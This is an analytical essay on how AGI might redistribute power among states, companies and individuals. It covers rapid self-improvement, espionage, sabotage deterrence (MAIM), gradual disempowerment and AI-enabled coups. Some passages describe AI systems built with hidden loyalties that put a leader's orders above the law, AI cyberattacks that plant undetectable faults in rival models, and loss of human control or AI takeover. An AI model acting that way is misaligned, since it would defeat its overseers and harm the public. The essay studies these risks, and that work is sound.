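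If Ding is right, a country could gain a great deal from AGI without building it. That would suit middle powers, but industrialization's effects on the rest of the world are less encouraging. In 1790, by CNAS's figures, Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. Machines and manuals crossed borders throughout that century. The countries that could absorb them, such as Germany, the United States and Japan, became great powers. Others fell far behind, and many lost their independence and, with it, control over their tariffs and investment.

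On AI, Ding told The Wire China that he thinks the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. The experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 leaned toward China, pointing to its record of refining technology from elsewhere. Both countries are already ahead. A small country that adopted AGI faster than either might become very rich, but it would still have a small population and a small army.

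### Open technologies and armed groups

Cronin extends the question to people outside government. She distinguishes closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons and battleships, which governments and experts restrict, from open ones, which the public can buy, modify and combine. She sees today's digital technologies as closer to those of the late nineteenth century, when amateurs and small firms worked on radio, aircraft and high explosives. She argues that violent groups take up technologies that are accessible, cheap, easy to carry and simple to use.

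*Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) reviews the book *Power to the People* and describes its two main historical cases. One is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel intended for mining and construction. He tried to control it through patents and his own factories, but competitors produced as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to regulate a product that railways and mines wanted. Armies thought it too unstable for artillery, so Russian revolutionaries, Irish nationalists and anarchists developed its use as a weapon before soldiers did.

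The Kalashnikov rifle, or AK-47, started as a closed technology. The Soviet Union adopted it in the late 1940s and at first kept it even from its allies. Under Nikita Khrushchev, it began supplying the rifle abroad for money and influence. China, Egypt, Poland and others produced it, and Yugoslavia copied it without permission. Cronin cites data showing that rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949 and 55 percent after 1950. She cautions that the rifle is only one possible cause of this increase. Colonial empires were also collapsing then, and both superpowers were arming rebels.

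Groups that succeeded in killing people did not always gain power. In 1881 the Russian group Narodnaya Volya, an early user of dynamite, killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb. His son responded with harsher policing, and within a few years the group had collapsed. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, objects that Cronin's theory assumes states will use their power well, although new technologies also help governments do harm. Avant cites the use of social media to undermine elections, and the Russian police state is an older example.

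Drones are the main modern example of a technology that spreads power to individuals and small groups. Students at the University of Virginia 3D-printed a drone and guided it with a phone for less than $2,500. Hezbollah, Hamas and Islamic State have all used drones. But in 2011 the police arrested a Massachusetts man before he could carry out his plan to attack the Pentagon with a remote-controlled plane. Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed the far more destructive attack on Saudi oil facilities in 2019, but the United States blamed Iran, so a state may have been responsible rather than an armed group.

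Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli gave reasons to doubt that armed groups or small states could match the drone forces of major powers. In "The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?" (2016), they argued that building a drone that can survive in a serious war requires an advanced aerospace industry, and that flying it over long distances requires secure communications, bases and trained analysts. In "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (2019), they extended the argument to other weapons. Before the First World War, Germany could match new British battleships within a few years. China struggled for much longer to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive espionage, because much of the necessary knowledge came from engineering teams' experience and was not written down.

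Horowitz considers stealth an exception, harder to copy than any other military technology of the past few centuries. China also now has its own stealth fighters in service, so the difficulty delayed China for a long time but did not stop it. Still, the Gillis' argument explains why cheap drones have not made armed groups the equals of states. A group can use a hobby drone to kill soldiers or close an airport, but not to control the air over a country.

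### How well the comparisons fit AGI

Unlike earlier technologies, AGI is expensive to develop but cheap to copy. Training a frontier system takes huge sums and a large concentration of equipment, as building the first atomic bombs did. But every further bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone who obtains a model's trained parameters can copy them for almost nothing. Whether AGI spreads as narrowly as atomic bombs or as widely as rifles therefore depends heavily on whether its developer releases it or somebody steals it. The Kalashnikov is a closer precedent than dynamite because it became open when Soviet leaders decided to export it. Cronin tends to treat commercial development as open, but a company can sell access to a system for years without letting anyone else have a copy.

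Controls on AGI would also work better at some stages than at others. Dumbacher regards AGI as an information technology, which has military effects only after somebody connects it to equipment or infrastructure. States have made binding treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons but only informal arrangements for the internet, and she expects the arrangements for AGI to resemble those for the internet. Pavel and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that AI lacked the chokepoints that make it possible to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. This is true of copying a released model but much less true of training one, which requires advanced chips that only a few companies can make. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. One of its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate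 military from civilian uses.

Even if every country could download the same AGI for free, those with more chips would gain more AI labour from it. If one country has 100,000 suitable chips and another has 1,000, the first can run a hundred times as many copies, and so put a hundred times as much AI labour into research, hacking or weapons design. The second might still gain more in proportion, because it had fewer experts to begin with. The number of soldiers limited how many rifles an army could use, whereas the limit on AGI would be chips and electricity, which a rich country can accumulate more easily than soldiers.

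The largest difference from earlier technologies, such as rifles and steam engines, is that AGI might itself supply the skill that adopters lacked. A system that could teach, write software and diagnose faulty machines would do some of the work of Ding's mechanics and the Gillis' engineering teams. Countries with few experts would then have a better chance of using other technologies too.

Advice from an AGI would help with some failures more than others. Expert advice might have helped the Soviet navy, which wanted working carriers but could not master them. It would have done less for the British navy, which had invented the carrier but whose admirals were unwilling to give up the battleship. An AGI could recommend a reorganization, but the people who stood to lose from it could still refuse.

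Cheap expertise would also make other resources more important. If every government could get excellent engineering advice, those with the most chips, electricity, factories and raw materials would have the advantage, and large economies have more of all four.

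## Arguments about whether the first state with AGI would dominate the rest

Access to AGI can create new poles only if the first state to build it does not use it to shut the others out. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough to overrule all rivals a "decisive strategic advantage". He thought that whether the leading project gained one depended largely on how quickly AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far above it within days or weeks, the first project would probably complete the transition before a second had begun it, but if the transition took decades, several projects could go through it at the same time.

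Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the idea to make a forecast about the United States and China in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated researchers could then do a decade's worth of work on AI algorithms in a year or less. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition's technology was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead.

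Both writers make much the same argument. AI takes over the work of improving AI, so whoever has the best system improves it fastest, and a lead of months grows into a much larger one. The leader then uses this advantage to gain weapons or wealth that nobody can match, before its rivals can copy the system, unite against it or attack.

### How fast AI could improve AI

The idea that AI could speed up AI research requires no exotic assumptions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the early stages of this process are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. The dispute is about how far the process can go before something other than a shortage of researchers slows it down.

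Chips are the most obvious limit. Researchers have to test their ideas, so a company that suddenly had a million automated scientists but no extra chips would have a very long queue of experiments. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) describes other delays. Today's systems produce at most a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) per second, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months, whereas early theorists assumed that an AGI would think at the speed of a computer processor and could double its ability in seconds or hours. New power supplies and data centres take months or years to build. Returns also seem to diminish, since each equal step in a model's performance takes about twice the training resources of the step before.

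On the shortage of chips, Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers would get far more out of each one by trying ideas at small scale first and making fewer mistakes. Beren allows that future systems might learn new skills as they work, as people do, without retraining. He also cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as exponential progress without exponentially growing effort. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

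On balance, these limits make it more likely that AI would take months or years to improve itself greatly, rather than days, though they don't stop it from doing so. By Bostrom's reasoning, a slower rise gives a second project a better chance of making the same gains before the first becomes dominant.

### Whether a small lead would grow

Beren argues that the leader can pull far ahead of its rivals only if its AI doubles in ability in much less time than the length of its lead over the nearest competitor. If each generation takes three to six months to train, a country with a six-month lead is only one or two generations ahead. Its lead stays the same as long as its rival improves at the same pace.

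Rivals can also steal the leader's technology. In Perry World House's volume on the AGI race, produced with RAND, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the leading companies are far from ready to keep a capable government out of their systems. RAND experts have estimated that reliable protection is years away. Brundage therefore expects other countries to stay close behind the United States, held back mainly by having fewer chips to adapt and run what they steal. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND adds that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then obtain the results through espionage and put them to better use.

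A stolen model soon goes out of date if its owner is improving quickly, so a thief would have to keep stealing. The leader could also improve its security, and Aschenbrenner wanted American AI companies to adopt the kind of protection governments use for military secrets. But strict secrecy is politically difficult. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on an online forum, points out that a secret project is easier for a government willing to restrict its researchers' movements and communications around the clock. That gives China an advantage over the United States, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner hoped for.

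### What a lead is worth against nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner and others fear that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or intercept every incoming missile. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's volume that neither is likely, even for a superintelligent system.

Fearon starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, yet neither country could safely invade it. Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the side with the larger army.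 If he is right, a country that grew enormously rich from AGI still could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

A disarming strike would have to destroy nearly every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work the first time, with no chance of a realistic test, and Fearon doubts that AGI could even estimate the odds of success. The defender has many possible countermeasures:

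- It can deploy decoys.
- It can cut its control systems off from outside networks.
- It can choose between plans by flipping a coin in private, which no amount of intelligence can predict.
- It can move submarines to inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal if AI makes the oceans transparent.

A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a state could smuggle bombs in. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against Russian airfields.

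Rendall and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning, writing that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if anyone may assume AGI has any power that physics allows, including control of people's minds, then no policy could help and there is little left to discuss. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be real, as viruses were before modern medicine. Fearon's case seems strong for AI at or somewhat above human level, because the obstacles he describes are missing information and untested hardware. It is weaker for a system far beyond human ability, because he has to guess what such a system could not do.

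The other contributors differ from Fearon mostly on what leaders will believe. Brundage warns that a government may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. The Cold War rivals had years to develop doctrines and open channels of communication, whereas AI can change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Mueller also thinks that beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than AGI's actual abilities.

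Sarah Kreps, another contributor, regards the long, uncertain approach to AGI as the most dangerous time. She would prefer fast progress that other governments can observe, and she thinks AGI could then help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. But she concedes that a government could put itself at a disadvantage by being open about its progress when its rival is not, a problem that a race would make worse.

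Even if Fearon is entirely right, nuclear deterrence prevents conquest more reliably than it prevents dominance. Russia kept its nuclear arsenal after 1991, and the world still became unipolar. A state with a large lead in AGI could dominate trade and technology and coerce the many countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear-armed ally.

### How quickly a state could use its lead

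Turning a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a working one requires building factories, writing contracts and training crews. Fearon expects thousands of small decisions at each stage, many of them contested by people whose jobs or budgets are at stake. Mazarr makes a broader version of this point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years between some advances and any practical benefit. If he is right, no country would gain an advantage in every field at once.

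However, the leader might not need a new army. Beren thinks the quickest route to dominance would be a cyberattack on rival laboratories. The attacker could delete their models or plant undetectably small faults that make each new system slightly worse than it should be. He thinks defenders generally have the advantage in cybersecurity, but he suspects that a full superintelligence would be very good at attacking. Gaining political influence or buying up the world's chips would probably take too long if the leader is only months ahead.

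The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical test. For four years after 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had by far the largest economy. Yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from controlling eastern Europe or building its own bomb. The United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders were unwilling to start another war. Bostrom accepted that a human government might hold back in this way even with a decisive advantage. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues instead that if several groups held such an advantage in turn, one of them would probably use it to lock in its power.

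Rivals can also be slow to act. The same essay cites the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which foreign inspectors first visited two years after a defector revealed it. A government caught building superintelligence might use token concessions to delay its rivals by a few months, which could be all the time it needed.

### Coalitions against the leader

A state could also come to dominate without a sudden breakthrough if its lead compounded. Beren illustrates this with strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a larger empire does more research, fields more soldiers and so conquers more land. Real organizations lose efficiency as they grow because their members pursue their own interests and misunderstand each other. Copies of an AGI might have the same goals and exchange information directly, so an organization made of them could keep growing for longer.

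Beren doubts this outcome mainly because, in games among several people, the others usually ally against whoever is winning once they see that the leader will otherwise win. The leader may be able to beat any one opponent but not all of them together. He cautiously concludes that many AI powers, which he calls "AI polytheism", are more likely than a single winner, which he calls "AI monotheism".

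Beren's argument is harder to apply to states. The powers in it are AI systems, so it applies only if governments stay in control of theirs. He also admits that poor communication and goals other than relative power made coalitions harder for historical states to form. In the games he describes, the shifting alliances usually settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength. If most members of a bloc depended on its leader for AI, the result would be bipolar, however many countries had joined.

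Beren also concludes that states that think a single winner would be a disaster should race even when they are behind and cannot come first, because a smaller gap leaves the winner less time to turn its lead into control. If many governments did this, the race would become faster and more dangerous for everyone.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes that great powers use the threat of sabotage to stop each other from gaining dominance through AI. Under this arrangement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, each power would watch its rivals' AI projects. If one seemed to be reaching for sole control of superintelligence, another would sabotage it by covertly spoiling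 a training run or, at the extreme, destroying data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every side from making the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would have good reason to act, because the only country with superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs" (quoted in Mazarr). If that country lost control of its system, its rivals would still be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues would combine deterrence with continued competition in AI and efforts to keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

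*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by RAND, disputes this proposal, and a later essay by Mazarr repeats its main objections. The RAND paper argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It adds that there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and that spies are unlikely to know for certain how far a rival has got. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it, which gives countries a reason to rush. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because peace then depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would not save them from retaliation, while MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first.

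A supporter could reply that even limited sabotage can deter. Ruining one large training run might set a rival back months, and a small chance of that could be enough to discourage a reckless project. Covert interference is a more believable threat than missile strikes, but it is also a weaker deterrent, because a government that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary software fault will not learn to fear it.

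Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether either country would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But American leaders accepted such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and leaders might do so again if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

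Other proposals aim to help a country withstand a rival's success. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. Their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr similarly suggests dispersing and hardening data centres, promising not to attack the other side's AI projects, and investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough for a year or two might have time to catch up. This is a better strategy than MAIM if AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects, but hardened data centres may not be enough if it advances suddenly.

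Rendall and colleagues want to avoid the race. They identify three risks for a country that enters it: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would reduce the third risk, because the United States could spend part of it on safety work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he took too much for granted, since the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. They also see little sign that the current American administration would use a lead for safety.

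They also doubt that a race to superintelligence has begun. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to get there first. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China some highly capable chips, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed it was in a race for world control. China could still decide to race if American leaders keep insisting that it already is.

### Conditions for one, two or several poles

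| | One pole | Two poles | Several poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI improvement** | Much faster than the nearest rival can follow | Slow enough for the second state to keep up | Slow enough for several states to keep up |
| **Theft and copying** | The leader keeps its systems secret | The United States and China can each imitate the other | Many states obtain near-frontier systems |
| **Chips and energy** | The leader can outbuild everyone or cut them off | Two countries control most of the supply | Several states have supplies that neither leader can stop |
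| **Military position** | The leader can disarm its rivals, or coerce them despite their nuclear weapons | Both leaders keep forces that would survive an attack | Several states can defend their interests without either leader's protection |

The main reason to doubt that one state would dominate is that nearly all the conditions in the single-pole column would have to hold at once. A state whose AI improves quickly could still lose its lead if a rival steals the results, and even if it keeps them secret, it may not be able to use its lead in time. But a sudden jump in ability could make several of these conditions true together.

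The arguments against a single winner are mostly reasons to expect the second-placed state to survive, and they apply much less to the fifth. A state needs chips to follow closely behind the leader, and the United States and China have far more of them than anyone else. Sabotaging a superpower's AI projects, or withstanding sabotage, takes intelligence services and infrastructure that few states have. If AI improves over years and nobody gains a decisive advantage, two poles are therefore more likely than several. Several poles would require middle powers to obtain secure computing power and armed forces of their own, and the arguments against a single winner give no reason to expect that.

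Some forecasts define "multipolar" so loosely that the difference is easy to miss. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a multipolar outcome a 25 percent chance and a unipolar one about 17 percent, but it counts any lasting situation in which no country has a decisive advantage as multipolar, so a world run by Washington and Beijing would qualify. The remaining 58 percent or so goes to catastrophe, chiefly AI taking over while countries compete. If people lost control of the winning system, no state would be a pole. These percentages are the guesses of one writer, who expects the leading project to try for sole dominance two times in three but thinks only a quarter of those attempts would avoid catastrophe, largely because haste leaves little room for safety.

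## Arguments about whether AGI strengthens governments, companies or individuals

Even in a world with several poles, very few people could hold power. AGI could shift power among governments, companies and individuals within each state without changing the number of poles. Some people expect individuals to gain power, citing how quickly ordinary people started using AI. Others expect individuals to lose power because they think rulers and employers will soon need them much less.

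### The case for individuals

New technologies usually reach governments or armies first, then companies, and finally the public. Andrej Karpathy's *Power to the people* (2025) argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, reversed this order. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, noted that 400 million people were using ChatGPT every week. He thought they were gaining more from it than Google or the American government was.

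His explanation depends on the abilities of the models of that time, which had passable knowledge of almost every field but were unreliable. Most people are expert in one thing at most, so a model that is passable at law, programming and data analysis lets them do things they could not do before. A large organization already employs lawyers, programmers and analysts, so AI makes it only somewhat better at work it could already do. Old software, regulations and internal rivalries also slow every change it makes.

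Karpathy added that his argument holds only while money cannot buy a much better model. He wrote that in 2025 Bill Gates talked to the same GPT-4o as everyone else. Richer buyers could get better results from larger training runs, more computing time per question and several models running together. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, reduces that advantage by making good performance cheap.

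The condition was already weakening when he wrote. In December 2024 OpenAI had begun selling a $200-a-month subscription that included a stronger reasoning mode. A company that can pay for a thousand AI agents can also get far more work done than someone with a free account. Ordinary users might therefore become more capable and still lose influence, because organizations gained more.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (2025) that people should choose which technologies to speed up, favouring those that help defence more than attack and do not depend on a central authority. He does not assume that AI will favour individuals on its own. He imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which a software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, and open-source instructions let any modern medical facility make a vaccine. Air filters also help, as do the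 60 percent of people who wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home when they test positive, and the disease disappears within two months.

Buterin argues that free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, everyone is in constant danger, and someone can become a permanent ruler by offering protection. On this view, giving everyone powerful AI without improving defences could produce the concentration of power that wide access was meant to prevent.

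Easy defence does not guarantee freedom, however. Medieval castles were hard to capture, and the lords who owned them ruled the people outside. Buterin contrasts castles, as the wrong kind of defence, with democratic Switzerland. Much depends on whether ordinary people can afford the defensive technology, as Orwell argued about weapons.

The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that there may not be enough time to rebuild the world's defences if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three. His preferred answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One method would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve their use every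 week. This would give those bodies enormous power, which is in tension with his commitment to decentralization. He would limit that power by exempting consumer hardware and by making each approval cover all the chips or none, so that the bodies could not favour one country.

### The argument from lost bargaining power

Ordinary people have influence partly because governments and companies need them. Workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to cooperate, and soldiers can disobey. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men for the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men aged 21 or over, and to those aged 19 or over who had served in the war.

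Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this source of influence without a sudden takeover. They think economies and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on human work and thought, so they run into trouble if they neglect people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

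The economy depends on people to work and to spend their wages, and what they buy guides what companies produce. Labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink and consumers have less say over production. Companies that insist on human supervision may lose business to faster competitors that do not.

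Governments depend on people mainly for money and force. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy, and an autocrat who does so may end up with a population that wants more rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies after about two generations of such investment. A ruler also needs police and soldiers, who come from the population and may refuse to fire on it. Taxes on AI profits could replace income tax, and AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace many police and soldiers.

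Companies and ministries can each have a sensible reason to automate, and together their decisions leave people with less control, without anyone having to plan it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to give everyone an income would solve the shortage of money but make people depend on a government that previously depended on them.

The early benefits of AI could also be misleading. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. The gains Karpathy described could therefore be real and still precede a loss of bargaining power.

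*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled for decades while AI was good at office work but bad at physical work, governments would still need nurses, farmers, builders and soldiers, who would keep some bargaining power.

Rights can also outlast the need that produced them. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and Americans did not lose the vote. Retired people pay less tax than workers and do not fight, yet politicians compete for their support. But their governments still need millions of workers, officials and soldiers, many of whom would resist if elections were abolished. The example of retired people therefore does not show what would happen if a government could manage without any of them.

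### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares governments and companies that will profit from AGI to rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes from their people. Building AGI takes a lot of capital, and few actors are likely to control it. Those few could earn large sums without employing or educating most of the population. Drago wrote in an earlier essay of the same name that AGI would displace people as coal displaced wood.

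Drago and Laine would treat it as a sign that the curse was taking hold if AI-related taxes rose towards the share of state revenue that oil supplies in Norway, about 30 percent, or Saudi Arabia, about 75 percent. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

Oil states vary greatly in how well they provide for their people, though. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that some autocrats build welfare states because they fear revolt, and Oman's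 sultan came to power during a rebellion.

Oman shows that rulers with plenty of oil money may still look after their people. But if its sultan did so because he feared revolt, the case offers little reassurance about AGI. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and autonomous drones to make uprisings much less threatening, so later rulers might have no reason to do the same.

Norway is a better precedent for countries that are already democratic. It had stable elections and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept this but think that few countries could build such institutions in time. Scholars also dispute how widespread the resource curse is. In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and mineral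 wealth to make them less democratic.

AGI also differs from oil in how it earns money. Oil in the ground usually remains valuable, while an AI model loses value as soon as a competitor offers a better or cheaper one. Strong competition could leave AI developers with small profits and governments with little to tax. This weakens the comparison with oil states but does not help workers. As AI gets cheaper, employers have less reason to hire people, and more of the income may go to the owners of chips, land and power stations. Wide access to AGI could therefore break up a monopoly without restoring people's bargaining power.

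### How a small group could take over a state

Seizing control of a state has always required many helpers. The men who tried to remove Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without such help. They consider heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies as possible coup leaders.

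They identify three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems designed to put that leader's orders above the law. Someone who helps build a system could give it a hidden loyalty that would remain after a government or army adopted it. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, cyberattacks or weapons development that nobody else could match.

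To counter these dangers, they recommend that developers make AI systems refuse to help with coups and that independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties. They also recommend giving several bodies access to the most advanced capabilities, so that no office or company can use them alone.

Giving everyone free chatbots would do little to prevent a coup of this kind. Critics of a government could use them to organize and to analyse official documents, but the outcome would depend mostly on who commanded the armed machines. The argument also depends on AI being able to replace most of the people who run a security force. Armies are slow to adopt technology that threatens their officers, which may give legislatures and courts time to set rules, but a leader who distrusts those officers has a strong reason to adopt it quickly.

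### Companies as geopolitical actors

In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021), the political analyst Ian Bremmer describes an emerging "technopolar" order in which large technology companies compete with states for influence. He contrasts it with unipolar, bipolar and multipolar orders, which are defined by the number of dominant states. In a 2025 essay excerpted by The Living Library, he argues that big technology firms exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, and increasingly over the physical world.

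AGI could strengthen his argument. A company with the best system could get more skilled work from its AI than most governments get from their staff, and foreign hospitals, banks and ministries might depend on it.

The main reply is that states still control territory, law and force. Data centres need land, electricity and permits, and can be seized by a government. Police can arrest a chief executive, who has no comparable power over a president. Even a company with its own army may lose to its home government. The East India Company ruled much of India and once had more soldiers than the British army, but in 1858 Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown. Bremmer accepts some of this, writing that technology companies "face constraints on their power to act" (quoted in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*).

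The reply is most convincing for strong governments dealing with companies in their own territory. A small country has little power over an American or Chinese company whose systems run abroad. It can ban the service, but it would then lose access to it. A company may therefore be much stronger than a small state and still weaker than its home government. Disputes in 2025 and 2026 over access to frontier AI have begun to test this.

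Companies and governments may also join forces. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* recounts that the futures Bremmer considered possible in 2021 ranged from states regaining control of a divided internet to companies displacing governments. By 2025 he was writing about a fusion of technological and state power. A government that can direct a leading AI company gains the use of that company's capabilities, and the company's powerful friends in government protect it from the law. Other countries would see what looks like one stronger state, whose citizens would no longer benefit from the company and government limiting each other.

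### States that are too strong or too weak

A stronger state can benefit its people, because a state too weak to govern cannot protect them from whoever is strongest locally. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs both a capable state and a society able to restrain it. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) traces how countries moved towards or away from this balance.

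| Type | State and society | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Shackled Leviathan | Both are strong, and society restrains the state | United Kingdom, United States |
| Despotic Leviathan | The state dominates society | China after 1949, Iran after 1979 |
| Paper Leviathan | The state has the legal form of a government but limited capacity | Colombia |
| Absent Leviathan | The state can barely govern | Democratic Republic of the Congo |

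The language models' answers mostly matched the book, although they put Colombia somewhat closer to the corridor than the book's description suggests. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the models' training data probably included texts that discuss it.

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier apply the theory in "AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" (2025), arguing that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could become a despotic Leviathan by using AGI to watch everyone and to replace officials who might question an order. If companies and private groups instead gained AGI much faster than the government did, they could outperform or evade it until people no longer accepted its authority, leaving something closer to an absent Leviathan.

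Suppose everyone in a country has an AI lawyer. People who could never afford legal help can defend their rights, but the courts may receive a hundred times as many cases. The courts would then stop working unless they let AI decide cases. If they do, officials may lose the discretion they once used to soften bad rules, and the government may gain closer control over judgments.

The order in which people and institutions adopt AGI therefore matters. Karpathy's account implies that individuals adopt it quickly and bureaucracies slowly, which would weaken the state at first. A government alarmed by that loss might then automate hastily and accept few limits on its new powers. A country could thus move towards disorder and then towards despotism. Bullock, Hammond and Krier want governments to modernize while ensuring that people can still question and correct automated decisions.

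### AI as a fourth actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and enterprises, rather than as a resource those three hold. It points out that AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and make financial trades with little human involvement. The proposal is based on what the systems do in society and does not require them to be conscious or have legal personhood.

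Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues trace five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories they share), authoritative and physical. They propose checks and balances modelled on federalism and the separation of powers, but only for liberal democracies with market economies, because the proposal needs institutions that can already divide power.

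Treating AI as an actor draws attention to decisions that no one seems to have made. For example, a bank's system can reject a thousand applicants without any employee considering them. But the bank chose the system and profits from it, so calling the system an actor could give the bank an excuse. It could also count the same power twice, because if AI reliably follows its owner's instructions, its power belongs to the owner.

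Counting AI as a separate pole makes more sense if people can no longer direct it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that power may pass to AI systems rather than to a small human elite. In the extreme case, governments would still be listed as poles even though no person in them could change what they did.

### Why many poles can coexist with concentrated power

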